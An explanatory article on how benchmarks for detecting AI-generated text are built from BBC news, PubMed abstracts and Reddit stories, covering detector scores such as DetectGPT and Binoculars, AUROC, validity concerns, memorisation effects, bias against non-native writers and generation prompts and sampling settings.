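# Benchmarks for detecting AI-generated text in news, biomedical answers and stories: how they are built and what their scores can show

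## What a detection benchmark measures and what validity means

A detector of AI-generated text is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Teachers use detectors on essays, and researchers have used them to look for AI-written newspaper articles and university application essays. Developers test how reliable a detector is by running it on texts whose authorship they know. A detection benchmark is a standard collection of such texts together with a rule for scoring the detector.

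The collection has two halves. The human reference set contains texts that people wrote, usually taken from a dataset that other researchers assembled for another purpose. The machine half contains one counterpart for each human text. To make it, the benchmark's builders give a language model (the generator) a prompt that includes part of the human text, such as its opening words, and keep the reply. Benchmarks often combine the same three sources of human text: XSum (BBC news articles), PubMedQA (biomedical questions and answers) and WritingPrompts (stories from Reddit).

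### From a text to a label

Most detectors give each text a single score, where a higher score means the text is more machine-like. They label texts that score above a threshold "machine" and the rest "human". Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off, because a lower one catches more machine text but also mislabels more human text.

In much of the research literature the number comes from token probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and it generates text by drawing from those probabilities. Anyone with access to the model can also run it over a finished text to get the probability of each token given the ones before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole passage, but the product is tiny for anything longer than a phrase, so researchers add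 up logarithms instead. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.04 and a log probability of about −3.2. The closer the log probability is to zero, the more predictable the text. Machine text tends to be more predictable than human text because generators are built to favour likely tokens, while people choose words to say what they mean. Some of the earliest detectors simply averaged the log probability per token and applied a threshold.

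A zero-shot detector scores text with an existing language model and needs no labelled examples. A supervised detector is a classifier trained on texts labelled human or machine. OpenAI, for instance, built detectors for its older model GPT-2 by training a smaller network, RoBERTa, on millions of GPT-2 samples. Training improves detection on text similar to the training data but can worsen it on other text. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) found these supervised detectors about as good as their own zero-shot method on English news, clearly worse on biomedical text, and useless on German.

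Commercial detectors such as GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai take a text and return a label, often with a probability. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram splits the text into segments, gives each a probability of being AI-written, and combines these into one label, which may be "mixed". Two good detectors can disagree. On 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human, GPTZero's labels matched Pangram's 88.2% of the time. Of the 118 disagreements, 108 were articles that Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human.

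*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) records advertised accuracies of 99.98% for Pangram on AI-generated text and 99.39% for GPTZero, both from the vendors' own evaluations. Outside comparisons give these services lower scores but still favour them. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked seven detectors and put Pangram first with a mean score of 0.982 and GPTZero second with 0.909, ahead of the open zero-shot methods. By late 2026, general-purpose models had also become detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), frontier language models almost never flagged human writing, and one of them cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

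### Two scores in formulas

Two zero-shot methods matter most for the history of the trio. DetectGPT rests on a guess about what happens when someone lightly rewrites a text. If a model produced the text, most small changes should make it less probable under that model, because the model had already settled on likely wording. If a person wrote it, a change may push the probability either way. Mitchell and colleagues call the resulting score the perturbation discrepancy:

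$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \operatorname{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

Here *x* is the passage, *p* is the model that scores it, *q* is the procedure that produces altered versions *x̃*, and E is the average over those versions. The score is the average drop in the passage's log probability when a few of its words change. For example, using invented figures, a machine text with a log probability of −200 whose altered versions average −212 scores 12, while a human text at −260 whose versions average −261 scores 1.

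DetectGPT blanks out two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. It repeats this about a hundred times per passage. DetectGPT then divides the discrepancy by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log probabilities, which makes detection slightly more accurate.

A hundred rewrites per passage, each of which the model must score, take a long time. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, dropped the rewriting. Their method leaves the passage as it stands and asks, at each position, which other tokens a model might have put there given the words before. One pass of the model over the text supplies the probabilities of all these alternatives. The score is the normalised conditional probability curvature:

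$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

where *μ̃* and *σ̃* are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability that the alternatives would have had. It expresses, in standard deviations, how much more probable the actual tokens are than the tokens that could have stood in their places. On XSum, machine texts from four generators clustered around 3 and human texts around 0. Scoring the XSum outputs of five generators took 233 seconds, against some 22 hours for DetectGPT.

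Both formulas measure how well a text fits the patterns of a particular model. Neither measures authorship directly, so the conclusion that a machine wrote the text is an inference.

### AUROC, false positives and access to the generator

Both papers report their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Below 0.5, the detector gives the human text the higher score more often than not. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.9907 on ChatGPT's news articles. With 150 human and 150 machine texts there are 22,500 possible pairs, so it ranked about 210 of them in the wrong order.

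AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a detector must set one. At a given threshold, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts wrongly flagged, and recall is the share of machine texts caught. On stories by ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT had a recall of 87% at an FPR of 1%, and 98% at an FPR of 10%. A detector can have a high AUROC but poor recall at the low FPRs that accusations of cheating would require.

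The false-positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as "flagged". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays written before ChatGPT's release, treating any AI label as a mistake. Both detectors made very few mistakes when only the plain "AI" label counted. When "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts also counted, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold.

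Results also depend on the detector's access to the generator. In white-box testing, the detector scores text with the generator itself or with probabilities that the generator's owner makes available. In black-box testing, it must use another model as a stand-in. Bao and colleagues tested DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT both ways on text from five open generators. Using a stand-in lowered DetectGPT's average AUROC from 0.955 to 0.874 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.989 to 0.968. ChatGPT did not offer the probabilities that white-box scoring needs, so zero-shot tests on its output had to be black-box. In these tests, Fast-DetectGPT used two small open models, GPT-J to propose alternative tokens and GPT-Neo to score them.

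### How the trio arose

Mitchell and colleagues introduced DetectGPT in January 2023 and used six datasets. They chose XSum to represent fake news, Wikipedia paragraphs from the reading-comprehension set SQuAD to represent academic essays, and WritingPrompts to represent creative writing. They added PubMedQA and the English and German halves of a translation corpus, WMT16, to test detectors on unfamiliar material. XSum, PubMedQA and WritingPrompts were first used as a set of three in one of the paper's experiments, which tested detection on two large commercial models of the time, GPT-3 and Jurassic-2. For that experiment, the team cut the sample from 500 texts per dataset to 150 to save on fees.

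Fast-DetectGPT followed in October 2023 and reused the six datasets. It presented its tests on ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the real-world scenario, and for these it used only XSum, WritingPrompts and PubMedQA, again with 150 samples per dataset and generator. The average AUROC was 0.96 for ChatGPT and 0.91 for GPT-4. The datasets probably lasted in large part because later authors could run new detectors on them and report their results beside these.

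These datasets were still in use in 2026. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trains and tests a detector on XSum and WritingPrompts, along with scientific writing and Yelp reviews. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) uses all three among its seven datasets and cuts each XSum article after its first 30 tokens, as the 2023 papers did.

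### Three questions of validity

An AUROC of 0.99 on XSum describes a detector's performance on a few hundred texts. Readers usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it, for instance that the detector can recognise machine-written news. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) compares benchmarks with intelligence tests, as measuring instruments whose scores support a conclusion only together with further assumptions. The more general the conclusion, the more assumptions one has to defend.

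The standard vocabulary for validity comes from social science. In *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. Validity is a property of the inference, not the method, so the same benchmark can support one conclusion well and another hardly at all. Their opening example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The taps were often correct, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to unintended cues from the people around him, not doing arithmetic.

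Shadish and colleagues distinguish four kinds of validity. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the figure itself is reliable, given the size of the sample and the method of calculation. The other three, construct, internal and external validity, bear on how builders put a benchmark together. (Not everyone divides the subject this way. *Validity*, a chapter of the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, treats validity as a single concept that different sorts of evidence support.)

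A detection benchmark has construct validity if its score measures machine authorship. This requires an agreed definition of machine authorship, and there is none for texts that combine human and AI work. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the amount of AI editing passes a certain level. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* draws the line differently in its benchmarks, so it does not score Pangram on texts in which a model put a person's ideas into prose. A low score there would have reflected the difference in definitions rather than a failure to detect.

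Once the definition is settled and the detector separates the two halves, internal validity concerns whether it could do so because of authorship or because of how the dataset was built. In a laboratory experiment, random assignment would even out everything except authorship. Nobody can randomly assign a finished BBC article to a human or a machine author, so any other difference between the halves goes along with the label. A feature that separates the classes only because of how the dataset was built is a shortcut. For example, if the human stories ran to several pages and the generator always stopped at 150 words, a program that counted words would get a nearly perfect AUROC. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* guarded against this by repeating its comparison on texts of controlled length. The ranking of the detectors stayed the same, so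 length is unlikely to explain it, but other shortcuts remain possible.

A result has external validity if it holds for other texts, generators and conditions. In 2023, for example, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.99 on XSum, 0.99 on WritingPrompts and 0.90 on PubMedQA when tested on ChatGPT's text. When Wang and colleagues ran it on the same three sources in 2026, with five newer generators working from instructions, it scored 0.65, 0.72 and 0.45. They attribute the drop to the instructions, and scores did fall when instructions were added in a direct comparison using a single generator. But ChatGPT had also worked from instructions in 2023, so instructions cannot explain the whole drop between the two papers. The generators and the small model used for scoring had also changed.

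The ranking of the detection methods changed too. On ChatGPT's texts in 2023, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.96 over the three sources, while plain entropy, a measure of how uncertain the scoring model is about each next token, reached only about 0.73, even when low entropy was counted as the sign of a machine. In the 2026 tests on the same sources, entropy averaged 0.78 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.61. By contrast, Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the image benchmark ImageNet from scratch, models did 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking, so the old scores remained a fair guide to which model was better.

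## The human-written texts: BBC news, PubMed abstracts and Reddit stories

Detection researchers borrowed XSum from work on summarising news, PubMedQA from work on answering medical questions, and WritingPrompts from work on generating stories. They used only some fields from each, and a dataset's name does not always describe what those fields contain.

### XSum: articles without their first sentence

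Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum to train programs that summarise a news article in one sentence. BBC articles suited this because they often open with a sentence, typically written by the article's author, that says what the whole story is about. The team collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, on subjects from politics to sport and weather. They used each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the "document".

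Mitchell and colleagues' released code for DetectGPT loads only the news articles in XSum, not their summaries. A score on XSum therefore measures how well a detector works on news articles. Testing whether it recognises machine-written summaries needs a different kind of benchmark.

Because the first sentence is cut, the human text begins at the article's second sentence. In an example from the original paper, the summary is about a light aircraft that killed a man and a child while making an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The document begins "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach in Caparica". A reader can't tell from this opening what the incident was, and a generator that has to continue from it may well write about a different one, such as a drowning.

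XSum is limited as a stand-in for fake news because its labels record who wrote a text, not whether it is true. A hoax written by a person would count as human, and an accurate report by a language model would count as machine. The human half also comes from a single broadcaster, which Narayan and colleagues gave as a reason for calling the dataset "not diverse". A low false positive rate on XSum suggests that a detector rarely mistakes BBC journalists' writing for machine text, but it is weaker evidence about local papers, tabloids or blogs.

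### PubMedQA: conclusions in place of answers

PubMed is a search engine for biomedical research. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 760,000 articles in it have a question as their title. About 120,000 of these also have an abstract divided into labelled parts, often ending with a conclusion that in effect answers the question. Jin and colleagues turned this pattern into a reasoning test, in which a program reads the question and the abstract without its conclusion and must answer yes, no or maybe. They kept the conclusion as a "long answer" that programs could use as extra help in training.

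The dataset has three parts: 1,000 items that two medical students labelled yes, no or maybe by hand, 61,200 unlabelled items, and 211,300 that a program made by turning titles that were statements into questions. DetectGPT's code uses only the hand-labelled part, so every question in the benchmark is the actual title of a paper. The code discards the body of the abstract and the students' labels, then joins "Question:", the title, "Answer:" and the conclusion into one continuous text.

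Experts wrote these texts to report studies, not to answer someone's question, and the texts average 43 words. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless describe them as long-form answers by human experts. One title asks whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. The "answer" reads: "Our study indicated that preoperative statin therapy seems to reduce AF development after CABG." The part of the abstract that would explain the study and the two abbreviations is missing.

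The researchers had their results in front of them when they wrote their conclusion, while the generator is given only the question. This matters for internal validity because a detector may separate the two texts based on whether they were written with access to the data. The same pair of texts would also be a poor guide to how the detector handles other writing, such as a doctor's reply to a patient on a health forum.

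### WritingPrompts: two authors in one text

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, wanted to train a system that first invents a premise and then writes a story from it. They took their training examples from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post premises and other users reply with stories. They gathered 303,358 stories from three years of posts. They removed posts by bots, deleted posts, announcements, moderators' comments and anything under 30 words.

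DetectGPT's code strips two of the forum's tags, including the "WP" that marks a writing prompt, and joins the prompt to the story with a space. The resulting "human text" usually opens with one person's premise and continues, without a break, into another person's story. Prompts average 28 words, so the 30 tokens that the generator receives as its opening may include little or none of the story.

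Mitchell and colleagues intended these texts to represent creative writing submissions, and how well they do so depends on the kind of submission. The forum's writers are mostly amateurs who post for fun, and Fan and colleagues note the many rare words and misspellings. A magazine editor or a writing teacher would probably see more polished work.

Later researchers have selected stories from the same forum more carefully. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares human stories with machine ones, and keeps only stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. It pairs human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, which makes it less likely that one writer had read the other's. It also removes by hand any duplicates and "paratext" (material around the story that is not part of it). Only 44 prompts remained after these steps. DetectGPT's code has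 no popularity threshold and no manual check, so a note such as "first time posting, feedback welcome" can end up as part of a human story.

### Which texts the code keeps

The code then narrows each source further. The table shows the main limits.

| | XSum | PubMedQA | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text in the benchmark | Article minus its opening sentence | Paper's title and the abstract's conclusion | Reddit prompt and story |
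| Average length before selection | 431 words | 58 words | 763 words |
| Minimum length | More than 250 words | None | More than 250 words |
| Maximum length | 512 tokens | 512 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Content filter | None | None | Drops texts containing "nsfw" or "NSFW" |

"NSFW" ("not safe for work") is the usual warning on Reddit for sexual or violent material. The filter checks only for those letters, so an explicit story without the warning stays in. The code also removes exact duplicates, but it compares whole texts, so several stories that answer the same prompt can all remain.

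The two length limits exclude far more. The upper one exists because T5, the model that fills in the blanks for DetectGPT, handles at most 512 tokens in this setup. That is about 380 words, by the common rule of thumb of four tokens to three English words. News articles and stories must therefore be between 251 and roughly 380 words long. The average XSum article is too long, and the average WritingPrompts story is about twice the upper limit. This leaves fairly short news reports and very short stories, and excludes brief items, long features and stories that develop slowly.

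The upper limit is measured in tokens, not words, so texts with unusual vocabulary are more likely to exceed it. T5 splits a rare name or a misspelling into several tokens. A 340-word fantasy story full of invented place names may therefore be over the limit when a plainer story of the same length is not. According to a comment in the code, this step also removes "low-quality/garbage content". But odd names and misspellings make a text improbable to a language model, and many detectors treat improbable text as human. The filter may be removing some of the human texts that are easiest to recognise.

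Later versions of the procedure differ slightly. A copy of Bao's *data_builder.py* that another developer modified and posted online keeps the same two limits but counts tokens with the generator's own tokenizer instead of T5's, so the same human text can qualify for one generator but not another.

PubMedQA has no minimum length, and its texts rarely exceed the maximum, so nearly all of the 1,000 labelled items are eligible. As a result, its human texts are at most about a quarter as long as those from the other two sources.

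The experiments use the first 150 to 500 texts that pass. DetectGPT's code fixes the random seed, the number that determines how the texts are shuffled, so repeated runs pick the same ones. A detector that does well against five different generators has therefore been tested on only one small sample of human writing.

### Old texts and what models remember

All three sources predate ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. XSum's articles end in 2017, WritingPrompts came out in 2018 and PubMedQA in 2019. Hardly anyone was writing news, abstracts or stories with a language model before 2020, so the label "human" is very likely correct.

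The drawback is that language model developers have had years to collect these texts as training data. A model gives higher probabilities to text it has trained on, and many detectors treat high probability as a sign of machine authorship, so they may flag these human-written texts as AI-generated.

PubMedQA is the clearest case, because most of its long answers were very probably in the training data of GPT-Neo, the model that scored the texts when Fast-DetectGPT was tested on ChatGPT. GPT-Neo was trained on *The Pile* (2021), a public collection of 825 GiB of English text for training language models. It includes 19 GiB of PubMed abstracts, which appear twice in each full pass over the collection. PubMedQA's long answers are pieces of PubMed abstracts from before the Pile existed. The Pile also contains 227 GiB of general web text, which may include the BBC articles.

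How much does this matter? The most vivid evidence comes from Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. Their zero-shot detector, Binoculars, uses two closely related language models and computes

$$B(s) = \frac{\log \text{PPL}_{M_1}(s)}{\log \text{X-PPL}_{M_1,M_2}(s)}$$

The numerator is the log perplexity of the text *s*, which is the average negative log probability of its tokens under model *M*₁. It is high when the text is surprising. The denominator measures how surprising one model's predictions are under the other at the same positions. This is a baseline, because some topics are surprising whoever writes about them. Human texts score around 1 on average, and Binoculars labels a text "machine" if it scores below about 0.9.

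Hans and colleagues tested eleven famous texts, and three fell on the machine side of the threshold, including the US Constitution, which scored 0.76. They consider this consistent with what the detector measures, because a language model is likely to produce human-written text that it has memorised. In a benchmark that allows only one label per text, these results still count as errors.

Famous documents are an extreme case, though, because they appear in training data many times, while an ordinary article may appear once or twice. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) gives a better idea of the effect for ordinary articles. The paper studied membership inference, the attempt to tell from a model's probabilities whether a given text was in its training data. It compared Wikipedia articles that GPT-Neo was trained on with articles it was not. The model gave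 the article from its training data the higher probability in 66% of pairs, where 50% would mean that training had made no difference.

They then replaced the unfamiliar articles with machine text, made by giving a generator the first 30 tokens of each article, as in DetectGPT. The familiar human text was more predictable than the machine text in only 20% of pairs when the generator was Llama 3.1, and in 39% when it was GPT-3.5. This suggests that memorisation narrows the gap in predictability between a benchmark's human and machine text but doesn't close it.

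Their results for scientific papers are less reassuring. On papers from the preprint server arXiv, the familiar human text was more probable than GPT-3.5's continuations in 61% of pairs and Llama 2's in 69%, so a detector that relied on raw probability would have done worse than chance. The two kinds of text scored roughly the same on a normalised measure that Naseh and Mireshghallah liken to Fast-DetectGPT. Part of the reason may be that scientific prose is formulaic, which can make it probable even to a model that hasn't seen it before. Biomedical abstracts are formulaic too, so PubMedQA may well be affected by both familiarity and formulaic prose. One could check by comparing the scores of its conclusions with those of similar ones written after the scoring model's training data ends.

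It is doubtful that a cleverer detector could avoid the problem entirely. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, proved that under idealised conditions the best possible score is the same for both tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

Here *P_M*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to text *x*, and *P_Q*(*x*) is the probability of *x* in human writing as a whole. For detection, this follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the ratio of the two probabilities gives the most powerful test of a text's source.

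The same ratio arises for membership. If a text *x* occurs *k* times in a training set of *N* texts, a model that fits the set perfectly gives *x* the probability *P_M*(*x*) = *k*/*N*. The *k* copies could have come about in two ways: all *N* texts are random draws from human writing, or someone deliberately put in one copy of *x* and the other *N* − 1 texts are random draws. The probability of seeing *k* copies in the second case, divided by the probability in the first, is *k*/(*N* · *P_Q*(*x*)), which equals *P_M*(*x*)/*P_Q*(*x*).

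Real models do not fit their training data perfectly, and most train on each text only once, so the proof describes a limiting case rather than everyday practice. The experimental results are still consistent with it. Koike and colleagues ran seven membership methods, five detectors and some simple baselines on both tasks. The methods' rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of about 0.7, and Binoculars, a detector, was also the best method overall for finding training data.

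Memorisation pushes benchmark scores down because it makes human texts look more like machine ones, so it cannot explain why a detector scores 0.99 on XSum. It could be one reason scores on PubMedQA are lower, and a detector might do somewhat better on new human writing than on these old texts.

### Newer texts and who wrote them

One remedy is to use recent human texts that no model has trained on, but their human label is less reliable. The audit of American newspapers that compared Pangram with GPTZero found that AI use was widespread and rarely disclosed, so a journalist's byline does not guarantee that a person wrote the article. A rebuilt PubMedQA could have the same problem, because scientists can have a model translate or polish an abstract, and the dataset's format would not record this.

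Even a modest amount of mislabelling can greatly lower a detector's measured performance. Suppose a detector is perfect, but 10% of the supposedly human texts are machine-written and get the same range of scores as the other machine texts. Its measured AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.95, because a tenth of the pairs consist of two machine texts, which it can rank no better than chance. Measured recall at a 1% false positive rate falls much further, from 100% to 10%. To flag only 1% of the "human" texts, the threshold has to be so high that it misses nine in ten of the mislabelled texts, and it then also misses nine in ten of the texts correctly labelled as machine-written.

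Discarding the recent texts that a detector flags would remove some AI writing, but it would also remove the human texts that detectors tend to mistake for AI writing. The false positive rate measured on the remaining texts would then be too low.

For this reason, researchers who need to be certain that a text is human-written tend to use texts from before a cut-off date. The study of admissions essays in the previous section measured false positives on essays from before ChatGPT's release. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, similarly analysed papers from ICLR 2023, the last major machine-learning conference whose submission deadline and author responses both came before ChatGPT.

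Ideally, a human text would be older than ChatGPT and newer than the scoring model's training data. For GPT-Neo, texts from 2021 until late 2022 meet both conditions. No text can meet both for a model whose training data runs past 2022, so benchmark builders have to choose between texts that the model may have been trained on and texts that may be AI-generated. They could also commission new writing under supervision, but this is expensive and changes the conditions under which people write.

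### Whose writing is missing

The best-known evidence that the choice of human writers matters also comes from Liang and colleagues. In March 2023 they ran seven detectors, including GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum and dated from 2020 or earlier.

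On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written. All seven flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89. These 18 had lower perplexity than the rest, which suggests that the detectors flagged TOEFL essays more often because people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, making their text more predictable.

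To test this, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's, and the average share flagged fell to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share rose from 5% to 57%. This supports the explanation, but none of the reworked essays was purely human, so flagging the simplified ones may not have been a mistake.

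The study's samples are also small, and its two groups differ in age and assignment as well as in first language. The paper also notes that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, an old model even then, and that DetectGPT was not tested. But the underlying pattern also appears outside test essays. Among 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity than those by authors based in English-speaking countries, even after adjustment for the reviewers' ratings. The difference was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.03).

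Mitchell and colleagues replied briefly in the DetectGPT paper that the biased detectors did not include theirs. They took the result as a point in favour of zero-shot methods, which work on any text from the generator in question. That argument is about catching machine text and does not address the complaint about false accusations against people, because a detector can recognise everything its generator writes and still flag too many humans. DetectGPT might do better, because it compares a text with altered versions of itself instead of looking only at how predictable the text is. But none of the six datasets in the paper was chosen to test writing by learners of English.

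Hans and colleagues ran such a test for Binoculars, using essays from EssayForum, a website where students learning English get help with academic writing. Binoculars was 99.67% accurate. Because humans wrote all the essays, that is about one false positive in 300. The result was the same for versions of the essays with corrected grammar.

This is much better than the 2023 result, and it shows that high false positive rates for non-native writers are not inevitable. It is not quite a retest, because the essays came from different writers on a different site. Correcting grammar also leaves vocabulary largely unchanged, and Liang and colleagues had blamed limited vocabulary. The 61% figure calls for equal care, because it describes seven products as they were in March 2023. It still circulates, and Weixin Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact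 on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025), repeats it.

The three standard sources cannot show whether a newer detector wrongly flags people writing in a second language more often than native speakers. BBC journalists write English professionally. Reddit's storytellers are anonymous, and the dataset does not record their first language. PubMedQA must include many scientists who write in English as a second language, but it does not identify them, so their false positive rate cannot be calculated from the benchmark alone. If a detector makes more errors on their writing, the average will not reveal it.

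The three sources also include no student essays, although these are among the texts that people most often check with detectors. DetectGPT's tests used Wikipedia paragraphs, written by volunteer editors, as a stand-in for essays, but the three sources don't include those either.

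## The machine-written texts: prompts, models and sampling settings

A benchmark's builders make the machine counterpart of a human text by choosing a language model, a prompt and sampling settings, which control how randomly the model's words are picked from the likely options. These choices can change a detection score more than switching detectors would.

### Continuing a human opening

The main DetectGPT experiments used base models such as GPT-2 and GPT-J. A base model predicts the next token in ordinary text and has not been trained to follow instructions, so a request for a news article may produce a list of similar requests. Mitchell and colleagues therefore used prefix prompts, which give the model the opening words of a human text to continue.

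The modified copy of Bao's *data_builder.py* converts a human text into tokens and keeps the first 30, usually about 20 words, as the prompt. The generator continues until the text is at least 150 tokens long, and the code cuts it off at 200. If any text in a batch has fewer than 55 words, the code discards the whole batch and starts again. In normal English, 150 tokens make more than 100 words, so only odd output, such as long strings of symbols, fails this check, and the machine-written half therefore lacks some of the generator's worst failures.

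Both token limits include the opening, so the generator writes only 120 to 170 tokens of each machine text. A BBC journalist or a Reddit user wrote the opening, which is the remaining 15% to 20%. The paired human text starts with the same words, so this part can't help a detector tell the two texts apart.

The size of the opening is easy to change by accident. The 2023 papers used 30 tokens, but the default in the modified copy is 120, with the total still capped at 200. Running it on a base model with those defaults would produce texts labelled machine-written that were 60% to 80% human writing. Two papers can therefore both report results on XSum with prefix prompts but test texts with quite different shares of human writing.

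For PubMedQA, the generator receives only the question, and the minimum length is lower, at 50 tokens. The detector scores the question along with the answer, and because the answers are short, the question makes up about a quarter of the scored text.

### Instructions for ChatGPT and GPT-4

Because chat models follow instructions, Bao and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 role prompts, which name a profession, a task and a length. The table gives the prompts as worded in the modified copy. They match the paper's description of the roles, but the copy differs from the paper in other ways, so the original 2023 wording may have been different.

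| | XSum | WritingPrompts | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | "a News writer" | "a Fiction writer" | "a Technical writer" |
| Request | An article of about 150 words | An article of about 150 words | An answer of about 50 words |
| Material from the human text | The first 30 tokens, minus the last word | The first 30 tokens, minus the last word | The whole question |
| Limit on the reply | 200 tokens | 200 tokens | 200 tokens |

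The code drops the last word of an opening because the thirtieth token may fall in the middle of that word. For news and fiction, the prompt includes an instruction to start "exactly with" the remaining words. If the reply starts differently, the code puts those words in front of it.

In the paper's news example, the opening ends after introducing a 40-year-old major accused of driving at up to 95mph in bad weather. The BBC reporter knew what happened next and what the court heard, whereas ChatGPT has to invent plausible details. The two articles share a subject and a first line, but a detector could plausibly pick up on the difference between reported and invented details, for instance if real reports have more unusual names and places.

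In the fiction example, a Reddit user's premise describes a man who invents time travel to cure his sick wife "and succeeds, only to find out". The premise is cut off just before the twist, so ChatGPT has to supply that as well as the story. The prompt asks for "an article" because the code uses the same request for fiction as for news. It also gives ChatGPT the role of fiction writer, which probably steers most replies towards a story, but some may read more like a plot summary. If so, part of a detector's success on WritingPrompts comes from distinguishing summaries from stories. An easy test would be to replace "article" with "story" and generate the texts again.

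The biomedical example asks whether an advance care planning model is feasible in community palliative care. ChatGPT has to answer without the study's results, and the prompt tells it to write as a technical writer, not as a researcher reporting them. The human text is likely to report findings in the past tense, while ChatGPT's is likely to give advice in the present tense. This pair is the least well matched of the three, even though the topic is identical.

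The developer who modified the code later added newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which introduced further differences. Replies from GPT-4o and Claude have a 200-token limit, while replies from Gemini have none. When a reply lacks the human opening, the code restores it for GPT-4o and Gemini but not for Claude. The option "davinci", which was GPT-3 in the paper, now calls a later model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. If a detector did worse on one of these models than another, these differences in the code might be the reason, rather than the model itself.

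### The part of the prompt that the detector lacks

Prefix prompts suit zero-shot detectors particularly well. A generator draws each token *x_t* from the distribution

$$p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

where *x*_{<t} is the text so far and *c* is everything in the prompt that does not appear in the text. The detector has only the finished text, so it calculates

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With a prefix prompt there is no *c*, because the whole prompt is the start of the text. If the detector scores the text with the generator itself, as in white-box testing, it can recover the exact probabilities at every step, except for any changes made by the sampling settings. The same is true of PubMedQA's question-only prompts if the question stays in the text.

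An instruction breaks this match. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, retell an example from Hans and colleagues, who developed the detector Binoculars. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The request makes the word "astrophysicist" almost certain to appear, but without the request the word is very surprising in a text about a large rodent, and surprising words make a text look human. GPTZero and DetectGPT failed to identify the reply as machine-written.

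The only information in the ChatGPT role prompts that the detector lacks is the role and the word count. People who use chatbots often supply much more, such as notes, a plot outline or a list of points to cover. Scores on the three benchmarks are therefore more likely to hold for text from a short prompt than from a detailed one. In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues asked whether a clever prompt could stop existing methods from detecting a model's output, but they left the question open.

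### How the generator draws its words

Sampling settings adjust the probabilities of possible next tokens before the generator draws one. Suppose a model gives four candidate tokens probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. Plain sampling uses these probabilities unchanged, so the 1% token comes up about once in a hundred draws.

Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* likeliest tokens. With *k* = 2, the first two remain and their chances become 67% and 33%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*. With *p* = 0.96, it removes only the last token, since the first three add up to 99%. Temperature removes nothing but changes the balance:

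$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature *T* of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.8, the four tokens have probabilities of about 66%, 28%, 6% and 0.4%. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given point, so these settings have more effect than the example suggests.

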